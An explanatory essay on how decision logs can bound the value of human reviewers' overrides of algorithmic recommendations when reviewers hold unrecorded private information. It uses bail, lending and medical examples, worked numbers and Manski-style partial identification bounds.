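# Bounding the value of human overrides when reviewers use information missing from the decision log

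## What does an override log record, and what does it leave out?

An override is a decision in which a human reviewer departs from an algorithm's recommendation. Courts, banks and hospitals use software that scores cases and recommends what to do, and in many of them a person still makes the final decision. The usual reason for keeping a reviewer is that she may know something the software does not, though people worry that she will reject good advice out of prejudice, fatigue or overconfidence. Anyone who wants to know which happens more often will probably start with the decision log, which records facts about each case, the recommendation, the final decision and any outcome that followed.

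An override log omits the outcomes of decisions not taken and whatever the reviewer noticed but nobody wrote down. Economists and statisticians have worked out what such a log can still establish about the value of overrides, which is often a range instead of a single number.

### A bail court and its records

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose bail judges receive a risk report on each defendant. The software adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, then converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention whenever the new-arrest score reaches 6. Judges may override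 the recommendation for any reason. In a sample of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

The court's data cover the charges, the defendant's criminal history, the scores, the recommendation, the judge and the decision. For defendants who went free, they also show whether the person missed a court date or faced a new arrest before the case ended. For defendants in jail there is nothing comparable to see, because a person in a cell can do neither. (The data do show misconduct by 1.4% of detained defendants, probably through miscoding.)

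The risk report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, which Angelova and colleagues call private information. These include where the defendant lives, whether there is a telephone number, a description of the charges, and any warning from the pretrial services officer, such as a perceived threat to a victim. They could recover much of this information by collecting the reports and coding their contents, because the city's judges generally decide from the report before the hearing. The hearing takes place by video, usually lasts less than five minutes, and seldom includes a question to the defendant. A judge elsewhere might hear a sister promise to drive the defendant to court, or notice that he seems confused, and no clerk would record either fact. Facts like these, which the reviewer uses but neither the algorithm nor the log contains, are private information in the stricter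 sense that matters for bounding the value of overrides.

Private information may have no predictive value. Examples from Angelova and colleagues include the defendant's appearance and whether the local football team won that week. A judge swayed by either is using information missing from the log, as is the judge who listened to the sister.

### Notation, and the same problem in lending and medicine

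X stands for the recorded facts of a case. A is the algorithm's recommendation, with A = 1 for release and A = 0 for detention. D is the reviewer's decision, coded the same way. Y\* is the outcome under release, which equals 1 if the person would offend and 0 if not. Here "offend" is shorthand for missing court or committing a new crime.

Y\* is a potential outcome, meaning the result that would follow from a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. A jailed defendant has a value of Y\* just as a released one does, but nobody can observe it. The log records the observed outcome Y = D × Y\*, which equals Y\* for people the judge released and 0 for everyone else. An analyst who mistook the detained defendants' zeros for good behaviour would conclude that every detention had been needless.

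The notation also assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how the judge reached it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this assumption can fail if a judge tells the defendant what the algorithm recommended and that knowledge itself changes how the defendant behaves.

Lending and medical testing have the same structure. In the lending example from *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022), X is the income and credit history on a loan application, D is whether the applicant got the loan, and Y\* is whether the applicant would default on it. In medical testing, X is the patient's vital signs and history, D is whether the doctor orders a test, and Y\* is whether the patient has the condition, such as a heart attack. In each field,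 the outcome is observed after only one of the two possible decisions (release, lend, test).

Lenders have long tracked overrides. A bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises US national banks, told banks that used credit scores to review reports on "the performance of overrides". But such a report can cover only some overrides. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved an applicant the model would have refused, but when the officer had refused an applicant the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

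Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Selective labels arise when analysts see the outcome only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. Those cases are not a random sample, because someone chose them. Child welfare agencies face the same problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for the reports that staff select for investigation.

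### An example log of 10,000 cases

As an invented example, a log holds 10,000 pretrial cases from one court. The algorithm recommends release in 7,000 cases and detention in 3,000, and the reviewer usually follows its recommendations.

| | Reviewer releases (D = 1) | Reviewer detains (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release (A = 1): 7,000 | 6,400, of whom 1,280 offend | 600 strict overrides, outcomes unknown |
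| Algorithm recommends detention (A = 0): 3,000 | 800 lenient overrides, of whom 200 offend | 2,200, outcomes unknown |

Two simplifications keep the arithmetic short. First, the 7,000 people whom the algorithm would release all share the same recorded facts X, so those facts don't distinguish the 600 the reviewer detained from the 6,400 she released. Second, releasing someone who then offends and detaining someone who would not have offended count as equally bad errors.

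The value of the overrides is the number of errors they avoid minus the number they cause, compared with following the algorithm every time. Cases where the reviewer and the algorithm agree don't affect this value, because the decision would have been the same either way. Excluding these 8,600 cases leaves the 1,400 overrides. The excluded cases include the 1,280 offences by people the reviewer released as the algorithm recommended.

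In a lenient override, the algorithm recommends detention and the reviewer releases the person instead. The log shows how each of the 800 lenient overrides ended. Two hundred people committed offences that detention would have prevented, and the other 600 did not offend. The lenient overrides therefore avoided 600 needless detentions but allowed 200 offences, a net gain of 400. This figure requires no assumption about what the reviewer knew, because the log contains all 800 outcomes whether she had excellent private information or chose at random.

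A strict override goes the other way: the algorithm recommends release and the reviewer detains. Call m the number of the 600 detained people who would have offended. Detaining them prevented m offences and imposed 600 − m needless detentions, so the net value of the strict overrides is

m − (600 − m) = 2m − 600.

The log would look the same whether the reviewer did good or harm. If 450 of the 600 people she detained would have offended, detaining them produced a net gain of 300. If only 50 would have offended, it produced a net loss of 500. The break-even point is 300, or half of the people she detained.

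In both calculations, each case contributes (D − A)(1 − 2Y\*), which is zero when reviewer and algorithm agree, +1 when an override corrects an error and −1 when it creates one. For lenient overrides, D, A and Y\* are all recorded. For strict overrides, Y\* is missing, and the reviewer's private information makes it very hard to fill in.

Treating the two errors as equally bad simplifies the arithmetic, but many people would reject that assumption. If an offence is c times as bad as a needless detention, the lenient overrides are worth 600 − 200c, which is positive when c is less than 3. The strict overrides are worth (1 + c)m − 600, so a court that gives offences more weight needs a smaller m to justify them. In lending, the two errors also hurt different people. D'Amour notes that defaults, which the lender can observe, hurt mainly the lender, while wrongful refusals, which nobody can observe,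 hurt mainly the applicant. A bank that judged its loan officers only by the outcomes in its files would therefore overlook most of the harm to the people it turned away.

The share of the total that cannot be observed varies from court to court. At the override rates in Angelova and colleagues' city, slightly more than half of all overrides are strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the opposite balance in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature bond. In the 948 cases in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, she was more lenient than it in 162 and stricter in 70. The labels "strict" and "lenient" are less exact there because some defendants pay the bail and go home, but the data still don't show what would have happened under a signature bond to a defendant who got cash bail.

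The example log also does not record what the reviewer would have decided without the algorithm. An analyst can rerun the software on any old case but, as D'Amour observes, cannot rerun the judge. A judge who has seen a recommendation also cannot go back to deciding without it. The Dane County trial dealt with this by withholding the recommendation in a random subset of cases. An ordinary log supports a narrower comparison, between the reviewer with the algorithm's advice and the algorithm alone.

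The result also depends on how the judge and the algorithm are compared. A judge may override because she ranks defendants differently from the algorithm, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did. To separate skill from preference, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The reviewer in the example releases 7,200 people, so under their approach the algorithm would also release 7,200, choosing the extra 200 in order of its risk scores. The count of 2m − 600 instead uses the recommendations as the court received them, to address the more practical question of whether the court would have done better to forbid the overrides.

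### Ways of dealing with the unknown m

The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume unconfoundedness, which means that among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to the outcomes that would have followed. All 7,000 people in the top row of the table have the same X, so under this assumption the 600 in jail would have offended, if released, at the same 20% rate as the 6,400 who went free. That makes m equal to 120. But a reviewer who detains people because of something she saw in the courtroom violates the assumption.

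Missing outcomes and private information are separate problems, and missing outcomes are fairly harmless when there is no private information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the two cases separately. If outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts, and every kind of person has some chance of release, the data determine a single value for an algorithm's performance. If the judge sees more than the log contains, the paper derives a range of possible values.

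Finding such a range is called partial identification. The analyst reports every value that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. With no assumptions, m could be anything from 0 to 600. A larger sample would not help, because the uncertainty comes from outcomes that nobody observed.

Sensitivity analysis falls between assuming unconfoundedness and assuming nothing. The analyst allows that the reviewer had private information, limits how much difference it could have made, and checks how the conclusion changes as the limit varies. Rambachan and colleagues limit the gap between the probability that a detained person would have offended and the probability that a released person with the same X did. In the example, the first probability is m/600 and the second is 20%. A limit of zero is equivalent to assuming unconfoundedness, and a loose enough limit gives the same full range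 as assuming nothing.

### When both decisions have uncertain results

The gain of 400 is certain only because everyone knows how pretrial detention affects the chance of offending before trial. But when a doctor chooses a treatment, such as whether to prescribe a drug (an example Ben-Michael and colleagues mention), nobody can know in advance what the patient's outcome would be with the drug or without it.

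Suppose an algorithm recommends a blood thinner to prevent strokes, and the doctor decides against it. Whether or not the patient then has a stroke, the hospital's records cannot show what would have happened on the drug, which might have prevented a stroke or caused a dangerous bleed. The same problem arises when the doctor prescribes a drug that the algorithm advised against. The value of an override is the difference between the result of the doctor's choice and the result the algorithm's choice would have had, and the second is missing for every override.

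A bail court would be in the same position if it counted offences over the next five years and not only those before trial. Detention may make a person lose a job or a home and so make later crime more likely, or it may deter. The outcome under detention would then be as uncertain as the outcome under release, so the log would also lack the counterfactual outcomes for the 800 lenient overrides.

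## Why do standard estimates fail when reviewers know more than the log?

Statisticians have three standard ways to estimate outcomes that nobody observed, such as those of the 600 strict overrides in the example log. Each uses the people who were released to estimate what the people in jail would have done if released. This works only if the two groups are alike apart from their recorded facts, and a reviewer who uses private information makes them differ in ways the log doesn't record.

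### Three estimators and one assumption

The first method is outcome modelling, also known as regression adjustment. The analyst uses data on released people to fit a model that predicts the chance of offending from the recorded facts X, then applies it to the people in jail. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) values recommendation policies this way, multiplying the chance of each decision by the outcome the model predicts for it. In the example, the model is a single number, the 20% offence rate among released people, which again puts m at 120.

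Inverse propensity weighting uses the chance of release instead. A person with these recorded facts is released with probability 6,400/7,000, or about 91%, so the analyst counts each released person as 1/0.91, or about 1.09 people. This scales the 1,280 observed offences up to 1,400 for the whole group, which again leaves 120 for the people in jail. When the log records more facts about each person, the weights vary. If the judge releases only one in four people with a particular set of recorded facts, each one she releases counts as four. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses weights like these in its estimator for the case where outcomes are missing at random.

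Doubly robust estimation combines the model with weighting. The analyst starts with the model's predictions for everyone, then adds a weighted correction for its errors on the people who were released. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 15% offence rate, which gives 1,050 offences among all 7,000 people and 960 among the 6,400 released. The released actually committed 1,280 offences, 320 more than predicted. Weighting raises this shortfall to 350, and 1,050 + 350 is 1,400, as before. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero, so the weights don't bias the estimate. The method therefore tolerates a mistake in either the model or the weights, but this protection doesn't help if outcomes among the released poorly indicate what the detained would have done, because both parts rely on data from the released.

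All three methods need unconfoundedness. In symbols, Y\* is independent of D given X, so that

P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0, X) = P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1, X).

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) describes this assumption as standard but often unstated. Economists have long criticised it. Heckman and Navarro-Lozano (2003), in *Using Matching, Instrumental Variables and Control Functions to Estimate Economic Choice Models*, point out that it amounts to assuming that some unspecified randomising device sorts people with the same recorded facts. Some people of each kind must also be released and others detained, since an analyst can't compare the two groups for a kind of person the judge always detains. So the estimate depends on the judge treating people with identical records differently, for reasons unrelated to whether they would offend.

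Heckman and Navarro-Lozano also discuss the defence that the assumption is harmless, since nobody can observe the missing outcomes and the analyst may as well set them equal to the observed ones. They agree that the data can't contradict the assumption, but reply that it is still a strong claim about how people make choices.

### Why the assumption rules out the benefit

A short proof shows what the claim means for overrides. Let p(X) be the share of people with recorded facts X who would offend if released, and e(X) the share whom the reviewer releases. Each case contributes (D − A)(1 − 2Y\*) to the value of the overrides. The recommendation A depends only on X, and under unconfoundedness D and Y\* are independent given X, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

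E[(D − A)(1 − 2Y\*) | X] = (e(X) − A)(1 − 2p(X)).

The right-hand side depends only on X, so it gives the reviewer the same value as a clerk who never met the defendants and released them by lottery with probability e(X). The clerk's choices carry no information about the outcome beyond what X already shows.

Now suppose the algorithm makes the best possible use of X, recommending release when p(X) is below one half and detention when it is above. Where it recommends release, e(X) − 1 is zero or negative and 1 − 2p(X) is positive, so the product can't be positive. Where it recommends detention, e(X) is zero or positive and 1 − 2p(X) is negative, with the same result. Overrides can therefore add value only where the algorithm has misused the recorded facts. (If an offence is c times as bad as a needless detention, 1 + c replaces the 2 and the argument is otherwise unchanged.)

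In the example, p(X) is 0.2 for everyone the algorithm would release, so each strict override has an expected value of −0.6, and 600 of them total −360. The total would be the same whichever 600 people the reviewer had picked and whatever she knew about them. An analyst who assumes unconfoundedness therefore assumes, before looking at the data, that the reviewer's private information has no value.

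The standard estimators assume the same independence condition that research on expertise tries to disprove. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) show that if an expert adds nothing to the recorded facts, her prediction and the outcome are independent given X, and they test whether the data contradict this. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the condition to the actions of college advisers instead of predictions.

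Replacing unconfoundedness with a weaker-looking assumption may not help. Unconfoundedness requires the decision and the unrecorded influences on the outcome to have no mutual information (a measure of how much statistical information two variables share) once X is known. The weaker-looking assumption is that they share no more information after accounting for X than before. *Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (2026) proves that the two assumptions are equivalent under its model's conditions if the chance of each decision varies enough across values of X. In that case, the weaker-looking assumption would also rule out useful private information.

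The proof allows one exception. X means the facts the analyst has, and the algorithm may use only some of them, so if the analyst can obtain everything the reviewer saw, nothing relevant is left unrecorded. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for a randomized trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision about bail from files, without a hearing. The judges saw the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they looked up online and, in randomly chosen cases, a risk assessment. The researchers obtained these materials and adjusted for the text of the officers' statements using numerical representations from an open-source language model. It matters a lot whether they captured everything the judges saw, because 46.1% of the cases in which judges saw the assessment ended in cash bail against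 a recommendation of release.

Unconfoundedness is plausible there but harder to defend where judges hold hearings. Collecting a few more facts may not help, since Heckman and Navarro-Lozano show that adding some, but not all, of the missing relevant information can increase the bias.

 

### Which way the estimate errs

Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) warn in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that the predicted and actual effects of an algorithmic policy can diverge sharply when unconfoundedness fails. This happens in the example log, where the standard estimate values the strict overrides at −360. Adding the gain of 400 from the lenient overrides gives a total of +40. A court reading this would conclude that its reviewer adds little value and should probably stop detaining people whom the algorithm would release.

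But suppose she detained them for good reasons, and 70% of them would have offended. Then m is 420, the strict overrides are worth +240, and all the overrides together are worth +640, so the standard estimate is 600 too low. For any m, the estimate minus the true value is 2(120 − m), so the estimate is too low whenever the people she detained are riskier than released people with the same record.

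Angelova and colleagues express the same problem as the difference between the offence rate among everyone the algorithm would release and the rate among those the judge also released. With m at 420, the first rate is 1,700 out of 7,000, or 24.3%, and the second is 20%. The two rates are equal only if the judge's decisions are uncorrelated with the risk of misconduct among everyone the algorithm would release.

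The standard estimate can also overstate a reviewer's value. Suppose the same log came from a reviewer who detains defendants because they look nervous, when the nervous ones are taking the charge seriously and only 5% of them would offend. Now m is 30, the strict overrides are worth −540 and the total is −140. The standard estimate is still +40, so the court would keep a practice that does more harm than good. The court would make this mistake whenever m is below 100.

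Comparing reviewers makes the problem worse. Suppose three reviewers each see 7,000 people with the same recorded facts. In each group, 1,700 people would offend if released, and each reviewer detains 600.

| Reviewer | Would-be offenders among the 600 detained | Offence rate among the 6,400 released | Standard estimate for strict overrides | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good private information | 420 | 20.0% | −360 | +240 |
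| Chooses at random | 145.7 on average | 24.3% | −309 | −309 |
| Follows misleading cues | 30 | 26.1% | −287 | −540 |

The standard estimate ranks reviewers in reverse order of skill. A skilled reviewer removes would-be offenders from the released group, which lowers that group's offence rate. The analyst then infers from the low rate that the people she detained were harmless. If the caseload and the number of detentions are fixed, each additional would-be offender she detains lowers her estimated value.

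A reviewer's skill can also inflate the estimated performance of the algorithm that might replace her. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case that look identical in the records. In the first kind, treatment reduces harm by 2 units and withholding it has no effect. In the second, withholding treatment reduces harm by 1 unit and treatment has no effect. A human who picks the better option 80% of the time reduces harm by 1.2 units on average, while an algorithm that treated everyone would reduce it by 1.0. But 80% of the cases the human treated are of the first kind, so an analyst who assumes unconfoundedness would predict a reduction of 1.6 from treating everyone. Because that estimate exceeds the human's 1.2, an organisation relying on it would replace the human with an algorithm that performs worse.

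### Information, preferences and noise

In the log, the reviewer detained 600 people and released 6,400 others with the same recorded facts. She may have used private information, she may have different preferences from the algorithm's designers, or her decisions may be noisy.

Preferences determine how much risk a reviewer will accept. Someone who thinks an offence is c times as bad as a needless detention should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + c). The threshold is one half at c = 1 and one sixth at c = 5. If the log pools several reviewers, and one with c = 5 happens to hear 600 of these cases, she will detain all 600 at a risk of 20% while her colleagues release everyone. She has no information that they lack, and the people she detains are a random sample, so m is about 120.

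A reviewer's overrides can also reflect both her preferences and her information. Suppose she correctly identifies 600 people with a 40% risk, twice the rate among those she releases, and detains them because she sets c at 2. Then m is 240, and her strict overrides are worth −120 if the two errors count equally and +120 under her own weighting. Even someone who knew m could not judge her skill by the sign of the result.

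A reviewer may also pursue aims that the algorithm doesn't predict. Angelova and colleagues consider judges who care more about new crimes than missed court dates, and judges who favour certain kinds of defendant for reasons the law doesn't permit. By law, judges in the city they study can consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when they changed the definition of misconduct or looked at subgroups of defendants. Both facts make other aims a less likely explanation there. A hospital or a bank might not limit what its reviewers can consider in this way.

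The recommendation itself can change what a reviewer is willing to do. In McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), the decision-maker faces an extra penalty if she departs from the recommendation and is wrong, perhaps because of an audit or public criticism. If both kinds of error carry a loss of 1 and the extra penalty is also 1, she releases against a recommendation to detain only when she puts the risk at one third or less, and detains against a recommendation to release only when she puts it above two thirds. Without the extra penalty, both thresholds would be one half. She might therefore have useful information about many defendants but act on it for only a few. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found evidence of something like this in a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations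 in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

Kleinberg and Lakkaraju conclude in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges appear to respond to noise as if it were signal. Angelova and colleagues report, for example, that after hearing a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores. They found no detectable change in misconduct rates at a given release rate. Noise that is unrelated to risk does not harm the standard estimate, because it works like the randomising device the estimate requires. This does not apply to the nervous defendants, because the cue in that case was related to risk and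 the reviewer took it to mean the opposite.

### Private information in an economic model

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models how these explanations interact. The algorithm has access to X, and the human has private information U, which may overlap with X. U affects both the decision and the outcome each possible decision would produce, so it is an unobserved confounder. Someone who knew both X and U could choose the better option in each case given that information. An algorithm with access only to X has to average over the possible values of U, which leaves room for a human to improve on its choices.

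Let Y(d) be the benefit that follows from decision d. When the algorithm always makes a recommendation, the expected result of the human's decisions splits into two parts:

E[Y(D)] = E[Y(A)] + E[Y(D) − Y(A)].

The first part is what the organisation would get by following every recommendation, and the second is the value of the overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the second part contains both improvements, where the human uses private information to correct a bad recommendation, and mistakes, where she rejects a good one. An override value near zero could mean that she has no useful private information, or that she has a good deal but her mistakes cancel out her improvements.

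The second result came from their online experiment, in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 hypothetical applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. A rational decision-maker could be right 76% of the time using either fact alone, but participants without recommendations were right only 69.5% of the time, so their decisions were noisy even when they had useful information. One group received the recommendations that would have been most accurate if followed automatically. This group overrode 19.7% of them and was right 76.2% of the time, about the same as if it had followed them all. Yet participants often overrode the algorithm correctly for engineering applicants, all of whom were good. Another group received recommendations designed to help with the roles where people were unsure. That group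 overrode more of them, 25.6%, and was right 81.6% of the time.

The researchers could count the good and bad overrides because they had decided in advance which applicants were good, including those whom nobody hired.

### Why a gain does not prove private information

The reviewer could have gained 400 from the lenient overrides without knowing anything special about the 800 people she released. Suppose that the 3,000 people the algorithm recommended detaining would have offended at the same 25% rate as the 800. She could then have picked 800 of them at random and still gained 400. Releasing all 3,000 would have gained 1,500, and a better algorithm could have recommended that from the recorded facts alone.

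Angelova and colleagues note that many pretrial algorithms are deliberately simple and may only roughly approximate the risk that the recorded facts imply. A judge who gives a defendant's probation status its proper weight could beat such an algorithm without any private information. This explanation looks weaker in the city they studied, because the risk scores there predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. But they could compare the two only among defendants whom the judges had released.

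## What can the log show with no assumption about private information?

An analyst who doubts unconfoundedness can drop it without making another assumption. She calculates the value of the overrides twice, first giving every missing outcome its lowest possible value and then its highest. The true value must lie between the two results, which economists call worst-case bounds, regardless of what the reviewer knew or how well the reviewer used it. In the example log, the bounds are a net loss of 200 and a net gain of 1,000.

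### Manski's bounds

The economist Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived these bounds for any data in which some outcomes are missing. The average outcome in a group splits into two parts:

average = (average among the observed × share observed) + (average among the missing × share missing).

We can compute every term on the right from the data except the average outcome among cases with missing outcomes. If every outcome lies between K₀ and K₁, so does that average. Substituting K₀ for it gives the lower bound, and substituting K₁ gives the upper bound. The bounds differ by (K₁ − K₀) × share missing.

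Manski's example is a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed a random sample in December 1985 and looked for the same people six months later to see how many had found a home. Of the 106 men interviewed, they found 64, and 21 of those had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20% (21/106), if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 59% (63/106), if all of them did. The researchers lost track of a larger share of the women (17 of 31), so the range for women is wider, from 10% to 65%.

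For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, the width of the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing. An analyst can therefore tell how informative the bounds will be before looking at any outcomes.

The method needs an outcome with known limits. Suppose a court measured harm in dollars and did not know the most that one crime could cost. A few enormous losses among the detained could make the average harm arbitrarily high, so the log would put no upper limit on it. But Manski shows that the share of cases above any chosen threshold still has bounds, since "above $10,000" is again a yes-or-no outcome.

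### The bounds in the example log

The log is equally consistent with any number m of would-be offenders, from 0 to 600, among the 600 strict overrides. The net value of the strict overrides, 2m − 600, therefore lies between −600 and +600. Adding the known gain of 400 from the lenient overrides gives a range of −200 to +1,000 for all overrides together. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is justified.

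Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows, from identification problems like this one, which don't. If the 10,000 cases are a random sample of the court's work, sampling error widens the range by roughly 70 at each end. With a million cases, for every 10,000 cases, sampling error would add about 7 at each end and the range would still be 1,200 wide.

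Recording more facts about each defendant would not narrow the bounds either. An analyst could sort the 600 by age or charge and bound each group separately, but each detained person would still contribute the same uncertainty, so the groups would add up to the same 1,200. Sorting can show which groups are more uncertain. Among the Minneapolis men, the range was 24% to 55% for those whose best job had paid $50 a week and 23% to 66% for those whose best job had paid $600. The second range is wider because the researchers lost touch with more of the higher earners.

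Even a wide range can show whether overrides help or harm, as long as it excludes zero. When the two errors count equally, the range runs from L − S to L + S, where L is the net gain from lenient overrides and S is the number of strict ones. It excludes zero whenever S is smaller than the absolute value of L. If the reviewer had made 300 strict overrides instead of 600, the range would be +100 to +700, and the court would know that her overrides did more good than harm without knowing why she detained people. In the actual example, S is 600 and L is 400, so the range includes zero and the court can't tell from the log whether her overrides helped or harmed.

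### How the width depends on the costs of errors

Let ℓ be the cost of a needless detention relative to the cost of a wrongful release, meaning the release of someone who then offends. (If an offence is c times as bad as a needless detention, ℓ is 1/c.) Detaining a would-be offender gains 1, and detaining someone harmless loses ℓ. The strict overrides are then worth

m − ℓ(600 − m),

which runs from −600ℓ when m is 0 to +600 when m is 600. The width is 600(1 + ℓ). Dividing by the 10,000 cases gives the general formula:

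width per case = (1 + ℓ) × share of strict overrides.

Here strict overrides are 6% of cases, so if an offence and a needless detention are equally bad, the width is 0.12 per case, or 1,200 in all. If the offence is five times as bad, ℓ is 0.2 and the width falls to 720, measured in wrongful releases. If the detention is twice as bad, the width rises to 1,800. Lenient overrides don't appear in the formula.

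Changing ℓ also changes the value of the lenient overrides, which becomes 600ℓ − 200. The total then ranges from −200 to 400 + 600ℓ. The lower end stays at −200 whatever ℓ is, because the number of strict overrides equals the number of harmless people released by lenient ones. In this log, the range therefore includes zero however people weigh the two errors against each other.

### When both decisions have uncertain results

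In the blood-thinner example, the hospital's records don't show how overridden patients would have done under the algorithm's choice. Suppose doctors override the algorithm's advice for 1,400 of 10,000 patients, and each patient scores 1 for a good year, meaning one without a stroke or a serious bleed, and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,400, 1,190 have a good year. Under the algorithm's choice, anywhere from none to all of the 1,400 could have had a good year, so the effect of the overrides lies between a gain of 1,190 good years and a loss of 210.

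In general, let r be the share of cases with an override and g the average outcome among them, with every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm's choice could have led to anything from 0 to 1 in each of these cases, so the value of the overrides per case lies between

r(g − 1) and rg.

The range has width r, the override rate, which is 0.14 in the hospital. Since g is between 0 and 1, the lower end is at most zero and the upper end is at least zero, so the range always contains zero. Each patient might have had the same result under either decision, and the log can't rule that out because it records only what did happen.

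Manski found the same thing for the effect of a treatment, defined as the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. If outcomes are measured from 0 to 1, that effect could be anything from −1 to +1 without data. The data halve this range to a width of 1, but Manski writes that the bound "necessarily covers zero". For overrides, the range without data is −r to +r, and the log also halves it.

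An analyst therefore needs something besides the log to determine the sign. This could be a variable that shifts the decision without directly affecting the outcome, such as random assignment to a strict or lenient reviewer. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* traces the bounds that use such variables to papers Manski published in 1990 and 1994.

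### Why the two policies must be compared directly

It might seem natural to bound the reviewer's errors, bound the algorithm's errors, and subtract. This gives a far wider range than necessary.

The reviewer released 1,480 people who offended. She also detained 2,800 people, of whom anywhere from none to all were harmless, so she made between 1,480 and 4,280 errors. The algorithm alone would have released the 1,280 known offenders in the top row of the log and detained the 600 harmless people whom the lenient overrides freed, which makes 1,880 errors. The 600 people detained by strict overrides could add as many as 600 errors, and the 2,200 whom both the reviewer and the algorithm would detain could add as many as 2,200, so the algorithm's total is between 1,880 and 4,680.

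Subtracting the reviewer's highest total from the algorithm's lowest gives −2,400. Subtracting her lowest from its highest gives +3,200. The range is 5,600 wide, compared with 1,200 before.

The extra width comes from contradictory assumptions about the same people. To reach −2,400, the analyst has to assume that all 2,200 agreed detentions were justified when she scores the algorithm and needless when she scores the reviewer. These detentions add equally to both totals, so they cancel out of the difference. Scoring the policies separately counts their uncertainty twice, which adds 4,400 to the width.

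Separate scoring doesn't make the range wider than necessary when the two groups consist of different people. In Minneapolis, men could have been anywhere from 45 percentage points less likely to about 50 points more likely than women to have found a home. The width of that range has to be the sum of the widths for men and women, because knowing what happened to the missing men would tell us nothing about the missing women.

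Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, turn direct comparison into a general method. They break the data into joint probabilities

v_y(t, d) = P(A = t, D = d, Y\* = y),

where t is the algorithm's decision, d is the reviewer's and y is the outcome under release. There are eight of these. The four with d = 1 come straight from the log. For example, v₁(0, 1) is the share of cases in which the algorithm recommended detention, the reviewer released and the person offended, which is 200/10,000 or 0.02. The four with d = 0 are unknown, but each pair has a known sum: v₀(1, 0) + v₁(1, 0) is 0.06, the share of strict overrides, and v₀(0, 0) + v₁(0, 0) is 0.22, the share of agreed detentions.

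The algorithm's error rate is v₁(1, 1) + v₁(1, 0) + v₀(0, 1) + v₀(0, 0). The reviewer's is v₁(1, 1) + v₁(0, 1) + v₀(1, 0) + v₀(0, 0). When the analyst subtracts, v₁(1, 1) and v₀(0, 0) cancel, leaving

v₁(1, 0) − v₀(1, 0) + v₀(0, 1) − v₁(0, 1).

Only the first two terms are unknown, and both concern strict overrides. All the narrowing comes from removing v₀(0, 0), the needless detentions that the reviewer and the algorithm agree on. Removing v₁(1, 1) does not change the width, because its value is already known from the log.

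### What the separation theorem adds

When policies are compared on measures other than error counts, agreed cases don't always cancel completely. Guerdan and colleagues prove a "regret separation theorem" that gives, for several measures, how much direct comparison narrows the bounds on regret, their word for the difference in performance. The key quantity is α, the width of the range of possible values for v₀(0, 0). With no assumptions, α is 0.22 in the example.

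For accuracy, the gain is 2α, or 0.44 per case, which is the 4,400 errors found above. For the share of detentions that are needless, it is at least 2α divided by the larger of the two policies' detention rates. For the share of would-be offenders whom a policy releases, it is at least

2α × v₁(1, 1) / γ²,

where γ is the largest share of the caseload that could consist of would-be offenders. In the example γ is 0.428, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 31 percentage points. The actual gain is 88.

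The table shows the algorithm's figure minus the reviewer's, so that positive numbers favour the reviewer.

| Measure | Policies scored separately | Policies compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | −2,400 to +3,200 | −200 to +1,000 |
| Share of would-be offenders released | −65 to +56 points | −14 to +19 points |
| Share of detentions that are needless | −80 to +93 points | −7 to +20 points |
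| Offence rate among people released | −2.3 to +6.3 points | −2.3 to +6.3 points |

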